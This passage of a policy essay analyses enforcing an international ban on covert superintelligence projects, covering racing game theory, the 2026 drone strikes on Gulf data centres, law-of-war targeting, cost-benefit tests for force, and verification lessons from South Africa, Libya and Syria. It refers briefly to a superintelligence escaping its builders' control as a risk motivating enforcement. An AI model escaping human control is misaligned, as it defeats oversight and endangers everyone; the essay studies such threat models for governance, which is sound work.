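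### Whether fear of war is enforcement enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an agreement to avoid superintelligence might need little forcible enforcement. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, a race to build it could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give the system's owners so much power at home that democracy would not survive. A government that understands these dangers should prefer that nobody builds the system, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

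In game theory this is a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table shows a state's own payoffs in both games, with higher numbers better. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's figures. The prisoner's dilemma comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which sets out the racers' view in order to reject it.

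| Own choice | Trust dilemma, rival holds back | Trust dilemma, rival races | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If r is the chance that the rival is holding back, holding back in the trust dilemma is worth 10r on average and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is better once r exceeds one in nine, about 11%, so inspectors would not need to be nearly certain that the rival was complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3r and racing is worth 2 + 2r, so racing is better even if the rival is certain to hold back, and only a penalty can change that.

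The 11% threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government races because it considers that the smaller risk. The government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20% chance that China would build one and bring about an equally bad outcome if the government held back. Evidence of a covert project would make a government more likely to reason this way.

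Their argument weakens the case for treaty penalties more than the case for relying on fear. They expect "the specter of such conflict" to restrain governments, which is an unspoken version of the threat that states would make openly under MAIM. This fear also works only on leaders who share their view of the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A government that sees superintelligence as a prize and its rivals as naive would still have to be deterred in some other way.

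### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

The war of 2026 provided the first clear evidence of how large commercial data centres fare under military attack. In the first days of March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The attack badly impaired two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates. Amazon designs these groups so that if one fails the others can take over, but losing two at once removed much of that protection. Banks, payment companies and other businesses had outages. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions and warned that repairs would take a long time.

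The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, since inexpensive drones disabled modern data centres. They also show that a customer with up-to-date copies of its data, such as a bank, could restart in another country long before anyone repaired the building. A covert project could save its weights in the same way but might find it much harder to rent or buy replacement chips, particularly under export controls. The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iran, whereas a cluster deep inside China or the United States would be far better protected.

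Civilian dependence affects both how much harm an attack does and whether it is lawful. Separate rules govern whether a state may go to war, but once fighting has begun, the law of war allows attacks only on military objectives. The usual definition comes from a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but lawyers widely treat this definition as customary law. The United States reads it more broadly than most countries and includes some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort.

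A data centre that runs an army's targeting software can be a military objective even if it also serves banks. Iranian media linked Iran's attack in Bahrain to the support such sites give to enemy military and intelligence work. If the building Iran attacked did provide that support, it could have been a lawful target. Amazon's sale of services to the US government would not be enough to make it one, because the attacker must have grounds for believing that the particular site contributes to military action.

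A covert training run fits the definition less well, because an unfinished model is not yet contributing to anything. But lawyers interpret an object's "purpose" as its intended future use, so orders showing that the army would receive the model could make the site a lawful target. If a project is feared only because its system might escape control, its builders may have no military plan. The law of war would then seem to protect the building as a civilian object, however dangerous the work inside.

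Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take feasible precautions and respect the rule against excessive civilian harm. The rule covers foreseeable death, injury and damage to civilian property, such as deaths in a hospital that lost its patient records, but not inconvenience, such as a day without a delivery app. Lawyers disagree about whether data are an "object", and so about whether damage to the data itself counts. Where several targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker should choose the one likely to cause least harm to civilians. That could mean attacking a substation, if it supplies only the cluster, instead of the server halls.

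Governments could reduce this harm in peacetime by keeping the largest training clusters away from cities and from computers that banks and hospitals need. Delaney lists remote sites among the measures that MAIM's supporters should favour. Separation would also make each cluster a more tempting target, because an attacker could destroy it with less harm to people and fewer political consequences.

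### When force would be worth its cost

The C/L threshold given earlier assumed that an attack was sure to work. A fuller test adds q, the chance that force would stop the project. If p is the probability that the project is real, L the harm that stopping it would avert and C the cost of using force, an attack is worthwhile, on average, only if:

p × q × L > C

In the earlier example, one sign of a covert project raised the probability that one existed (p) to about 0.3, and a second independent sign raised it to about 0.77. If an attack has an even chance of success (q = 0.5), L must be more than 6.7 times C after one sign and more than 2.6 times C after two. Out of 100 attacks made after one sign, 70 would hit a state with no project, 15 would stop a real project and 15 would fail to stop one. After two signs, 23 out of 100 would hit a state with no project.

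Better evidence has less effect after that point. Increasing p from 0.77 to 0.95 reduces the required ratio only from 2.6 to 2.1, because half of the attacks would still fail. If p stayed at 0.77 and q rose to 0.9, the ratio would fall to 1.4. If an accuser has good evidence but does not know where the weights are, more proof that the project exists will not solve that problem.

The test overstates the case for force if an attack only delays the project. The last column of the table covers the case in which even a successful attack would avert only a fifth of the harm, because the owner would rebuild.

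| Chance the project is real | L ÷ C needed if success ends the danger | L ÷ C needed if success averts a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.7 | 33 |
| 0.77 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 11 |

The formula leaves out the alternatives. An attack could pass the test and still be a worse choice than an inspection or a hold on chip deliveries, which might achieve nearly as much with a small fraction of the harm. The formula also leaves out the target's reaction. An innocent state bombed over an imaginary AI project might respond by starting a real one, much as Iraq may have done after the Osirak raid. C should include that danger, the loss of inspectors' access, and the added incentive for other states to hide their work. The test can also be too strict, because delay has some value of its own if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

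L is the most uncertain of the four quantities. It is the average harm from letting the project continue, so a catastrophe counts only in proportion to its likelihood. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) shows that specialists are far from agreeing even on the military part of the question, which includes whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive tools into more hands.

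If the target has nuclear weapons, C changes much more than anything else in the test. Let e be the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war. Suppose that such a war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent, and that the project, if left alone, would have a 10% chance of causing that catastrophe. Even if the attack did no other harm, it would be worthwhile only if e were smaller than p × q × 0.1. This limit is 1.5% with one sign of a project and about 3.9% with two. If the AI catastrophe would leave no survivors, making it ten times as bad as the war, the limits would rise to 15% and 39%.

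No government can estimate the chance of nuclear escalation to within a few percentage points, so under the first assumption, bombing a data centre in China or the United States would almost never pass the test. Covert sabotage may carry a much smaller risk, which is why MAIM's escalation ladder starts with it, but its q is probably smaller too. Against a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, C could be far lower, but L would usually be lower too.

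## Ending the response and checking that the project has stopped

States that punish a covert AI project usually want its owner to give it up, but the owner has little reason to do so unless it expects the punishment to stop afterwards. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied assurance "And if you stop I won't." Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a very strong state could still punish a rival that had given way. They tested this by surveying Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. Greater Chinese power had both effects, while a record of Chinese restraint made the assurances more believable. Government leaders might react differently.

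Some simple arithmetic shows why a harsher threat may achieve little. Let V be the value of the project to its owner and P the cost of the punishment. Let d be the chance of punishment if the state keeps the project, and k the chance if it gives the project up. The state gains by giving up only if:

(d − k) × P > V

Suppose a state has a 90% chance of being punished if it refuses to comply (d) and a 60% chance of being punished even if it complies (k). Only the difference, 30% of the punishment, counts as a reason to comply. Raising d to 100% would increase this to 40%, while leaving d at 90% and cutting k to 20% would increase it to 70%.

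The United States seems to have had this problem often. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, explains how even a sincere accuser can fail to reassure its target. The accuser may tie several demands to one punishment, so that meeting one demand brings no relief. Its allies or legislature may keep punishing the target anyway. A confession may also reveal new offences and lead to new demands. Saddam Hussein admitted only what he thought other governments already knew about his weapons, and came to see his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

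American chip controls on China are meant to preserve the American lead in AI as well as to prevent military use, so China could not expect Washington to lift them if it closed a secret project. Washington would need to impose a separate penalty for the project and promise to lift that penalty once the project closed. A usable offer states exactly what must stop, what evidence will prove that it has stopped, and when each penalty will end.

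### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh when its government ended the programme in 1989. Technicians took the weapons apart and melted down the uranium. They finished returning it to the country's atomic energy corporation in September 1991, ten days before an inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the secret documents.

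Inspectors had never seen South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, and they checked that it had ended mainly by accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they used thousands of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant could have made, then compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. The figures did not match at first, but the gap shrank as the inspectors studied shutdowns and chemical losses. They also compared the numbers on surviving weapon parts with old log books. Some gaps remained because nobody had recorded the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme. The agency said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

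Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on work as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The first of Kelley's six lessons is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. Other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under inspection, and Kelley contrasts this with their treatment of Libya.

South Africa's leaders dismantled their nuclear weapons to keep them from a future Black-majority government. Foreign pressure doesn't explain the decision well. According to Pauly, the leaders had resisted that pressure in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. Even when they dismantled the weapons, they planned to conceal the old programme from the IAEA. In September 1992, inspectors reported no sign that South Africa's list of nuclear material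 was incomplete. Six months later, they learned officially that the material had been in bombs. An audit of an AI project could similarly account for every chip without revealing what the chips had been used for.

### Libya and the fall of Gaddafi

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up the country's chemical weapons and its failing nuclear weapons programme, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq, which is usually said to have frightened Gaddafi into the deal, prompted him to consider one but also made him fear that the Americans would disarm him and then attack, so he asked for more assurance. The American and British governments kept likely opponents of a deal away from the talks. They also showed Libya what they had learned about its supplier, the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.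 Q. Khan, so that Gaddafi could see how little a confession would add to what they knew.

Inspectors were still surprised to learn that the network had supplied Libya with drawings for a bomb. The United States removed nuclear equipment and material from the country, including a storage cylinder of uranium compound, so other governments did not have to trust Libya to guard the material.

In 2011 an uprising began against Gaddafi, and American and British aircraft joined a campaign that the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians. The campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and they killed him that October. The intervention had nothing to do with his old weapons programmes, but that does little to reassure a ruler considering a similar bargain. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a way of disarming Libya before invading it. For his part, Gaddafi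 had concealed chemical weapons, which the new Libyan authorities soon declared. Pauly points out that Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, so the broken assurance did not make later bargains impossible, though it probably led states to demand more in return.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Bashar al-Assad's forces later used sarin and chlorine against rebel areas. Assad had a strong reason to hand over enough to prevent the strikes but much less reason to hand over the rest.

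The undeclared part of Syria's chemical weapons programme began to come to light after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Assad had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that the OPCW had information suggesting more than 100 others. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its team had found dozens of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Newsday describes them as bombs and rockets. Syria's UN envoy later said that destruction had begun, the first on Syrian soil for more than a decade, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

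The 2013 agreement was still worth having, because it removed over a thousand tonnes of chemicals from a country at war. But the remaining sites were opened only by a new government, which had every reason to expose its predecessor. Monitoring can also last for years. In 2026 the OPCW was still issuing the monthly reports on Syria that its Council had ordered in September 2013 (OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025)).

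### What an AI project would have to give up

The IAEA's team in South Africa counted a weapon part as destroyed if nobody could restore it "faster or more economically than it could be redesigned or rebuilt". A crushed chip meets that test, but a deleted model does not if its owner has kept a copy, because copying the file back takes hours and training the model again takes months.

Chips are the easiest part of a project to take away. Inspectors could destroy them or move them to a monitored data centre, where the owner could keep using them for permitted work. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and the owner may not destroy chips unobserved. This prevents a state from explaining missing chips by saying it scrapped them.

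Inspectors could also audit past computing much as the IAEA audited uranium. A site that ran 10,000 H100s for 200 days, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, could have performed about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the owner declares training runs totaling 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then 1.9 × 10^25 is unexplained, which is 19 times the MIRI ceiling for a single run. Breakdowns and idle time might explain a gap that large, but inspectors would need electricity records and system logs to tell. The owner should preserve these records and let inspectors study them before anyone wipes the machines.

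After a project stops, its researchers would still know how to rebuild it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work, so they think states could keep track of many of them. They propose interviews, checks on where former researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They cite the precedent of a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Such jobs would probably work better than surveillance alone. The draft also lets a researcher's own government supervise the interviews, which protects against mistreatment but makes frank answers less likely.

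### Why deletion proves so little

Inspectors can watch an engineer erase a model from a drive, and technical tests can confirm that it is gone, but neither shows whether the state has kept a copy elsewhere. A state with a hidden copy would let inspectors watch the deletion as readily as an honest state would. If they thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy before the deletion, they should still think so afterward. A hidden copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public.

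Enforcement therefore has to rely mainly on controlling chips, because a hidden copy needs hardware to run on, but small clusters could still escape monitoring. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just enough to run that model. In principle, it could also train the model further, and would take about six months to reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for retraining an existing model. Running thousands of copies at once for AI research would require hundreds or thousands of chips. Monitoring can make use on that scale difficult, but a single copy that finds flaws in foreign computer networks might remain useful to its owner for years.

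Monitoring would also have to become stricter over time. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, after three years 16 chips could do work that takes about 430 today. Even a state that had really closed its project would face tighter limits every year, and it would find them hard to accept unless every other state faced them too.

### Who decides that the threat has passed

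The MIRI draft requires protective action to end "without delay" once any one of several conditions is met: the coalition of member states certifies that the forbidden work has stopped; the target surrenders or destroys its large chip clusters, with verification; or the acting state tells the agreement's technical body that "the threat has abated", in the wording on If Anyone Builds It.

That last clause can only shorten an attack, because either of the other conditions is also enough to end one, although it seems to make the attacker the judge of its own case. The danger is that the acting state may stop too early. If it wanted to announce a success, it could declare an AI project finished, as President Trump declared Iran's enrichment plants "obliterated", and leave the other members unsure whether the project still existed. The acting state should be free to stop attacking whenever it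 likes, but its announcement should not end the inspections.

A worse flaw in certification is that any member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so if the United States had attacked a data centre, it could apparently block the certificate that would oblige it to stop. The target could then end the attack only by giving up its chips. That demand is reasonable if the state is guilty, but it would force an innocent state to surrender a lawful data centre. The draft also has no rule for ending any sanctions imposed before or after an attack.

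A better rule would let the target ask for certification and require an answer within, say, 30 days. The acting state would have no vote, and permission to use force would lapse unless the other members renewed it. With only the United States and China on the Council, the acting state's main rival would decide alone, so an independent panel would have to decide instead.

Whoever decides when to end the response will have to accept something less than proof. Inspectors cannot show that no copy of a model exists anywhere, just as the IAEA could not show that South Africa had hidden nothing. They can report that they checked certain sites, records and people and found no evidence of continuing work. The offer should commit to relief if inspectors report this. Otherwise the accusers can always ask for one more search, and Kelley warns that some governments may refuse to accept even a successful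 disarmament.

### When the accusation was wrong

An accuser has little incentive to admit a mistake. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, which the US government said was linked to the production of nerve gas. The main physical evidence was a soil sample, and many outside experts came to doubt the charge. The government never withdrew it or paid for the factory, and American courts dismissed the owner's claim. The United States did pay China after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, giving $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims. But that mistake was much harder to deny, and China had far more influence than Sudan.

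International law requires a state to make full reparation for an unlawful act, but not for a lawful one such as refusing to sell chips, even if the suspicion behind the refusal was false. The MIRI draft would not fill this gap. Its Council could penalise a member for an unjustified attack, but no clause provides for compensating the victim.

An AI agreement could require an independent panel to review every case within a few months and publish any errors it finds. The accusing states could pay beforehand into a fund to compensate innocent states. Compensation would be cheap if the measures were mild. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, idling 10,000 H100s for 60 days would cost their owner about $29 million. Replacing the same chips after an attack would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, not counting the building or any deaths. Richer states should pay more into the fund, because a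 flat charge could deter a poor country from reporting a real danger. Compensation would also help inspectors find real projects, since an innocent state would have less to lose by letting them pause its work.

### Whether a leading power can promise restraint

A state that gives up its AI project may be more afraid of what its rivals will do with theirs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries if it were about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. They do not assume that such dominance is possible, since a rival might attack merely out of fear that it is.

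They expect ordinary promises to lose force for two reasons. A government's behavior while others can check it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they cannot, and its leaders or their aims may change in the meantime. In their model of the first problem, an aggressive government that would gain V_D from dominating its rivals keeps a promise only if the cost of breaking it, m, is at least as large as V_D. Suppose that a public pledge puts 10 units of reputation and trade at risk. The pledge is credible while dominance is worth 5 units, but not once better AI has raised that value to 50. The cost of breaking the promise may also fall, because a dominant state has less need of other countries' goodwill.

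An expensive gesture made in advance does not solve this. An aggressive government would make it too, since it has even more to gain from a rival's patience. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it behaves well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth too little to restrain a government that expected dominance, and a powerful enough state might take them back by force.

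They also consider measures that would make an attack impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with one. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. A rival would also need proof that the United States was not hiding other advanced systems, and the United States would have the same difficulty proving this as the suspected state.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure whether the United States could dominate them or would want to. A promise to such a rival only has to reduce the apparent danger enough that an attack no longer seems worthwhile, and it only has to last until the rival catches up or the two sides reach a firmer agreement. This is plausible while the lead is small, which is a good reason to make such commitments early. A shared ceiling on training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would help more than a promise alone because it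 would also limit how much a country could gain by leading.

### What the enforcers would have to offer

The schedule below shows what an offer to a suspected state might contain. No government has adopted it, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Time | The suspected state | The enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Receives a written demand limited to the covert project | Summarise what they already know and promise not to attack while the state meets the deadlines |
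| 5 days | Pauses the cluster and preserves its records | Add no new penalties |
| 30 days | Declares its chips, training runs, copies of the weights and staff, and admits inspectors | Lift some penalties and waive punishment for anything declared |
| 90 days | Moves its chips to monitored sites or destroys them, and deletes the weights | End all penalties tied to the project and allow monitored use of AI chips |
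| Every year | Accepts further checks | Publish the inspectors' findings and keep up supplies |

Waiving punishment for declared violations removes a reason to hide them, and summarising the evidence shows the state that a partial confession will be detected. The summary could expose an informant, so the accusers might have to leave out their best evidence. The promise not to attack should come from every state able to attack, because an American promise would mean little if an ally could still bomb the site. The American government would also need Congress to agree in advance to lift any sanctions Congress had imposed.

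Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly offer its members monitored computing power. Other states might start secret projects in order to be rewarded for stopping. The enforcers can reduce this risk by offering a state that gives up its project only what compliant states already have, and by restoring the penalties if it starts again.

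A small country that depends on imported chips might accept such terms. China would probably want the United States to stop comparable work and admit inspectors too, because otherwise it would give up its project while its main rival continued.
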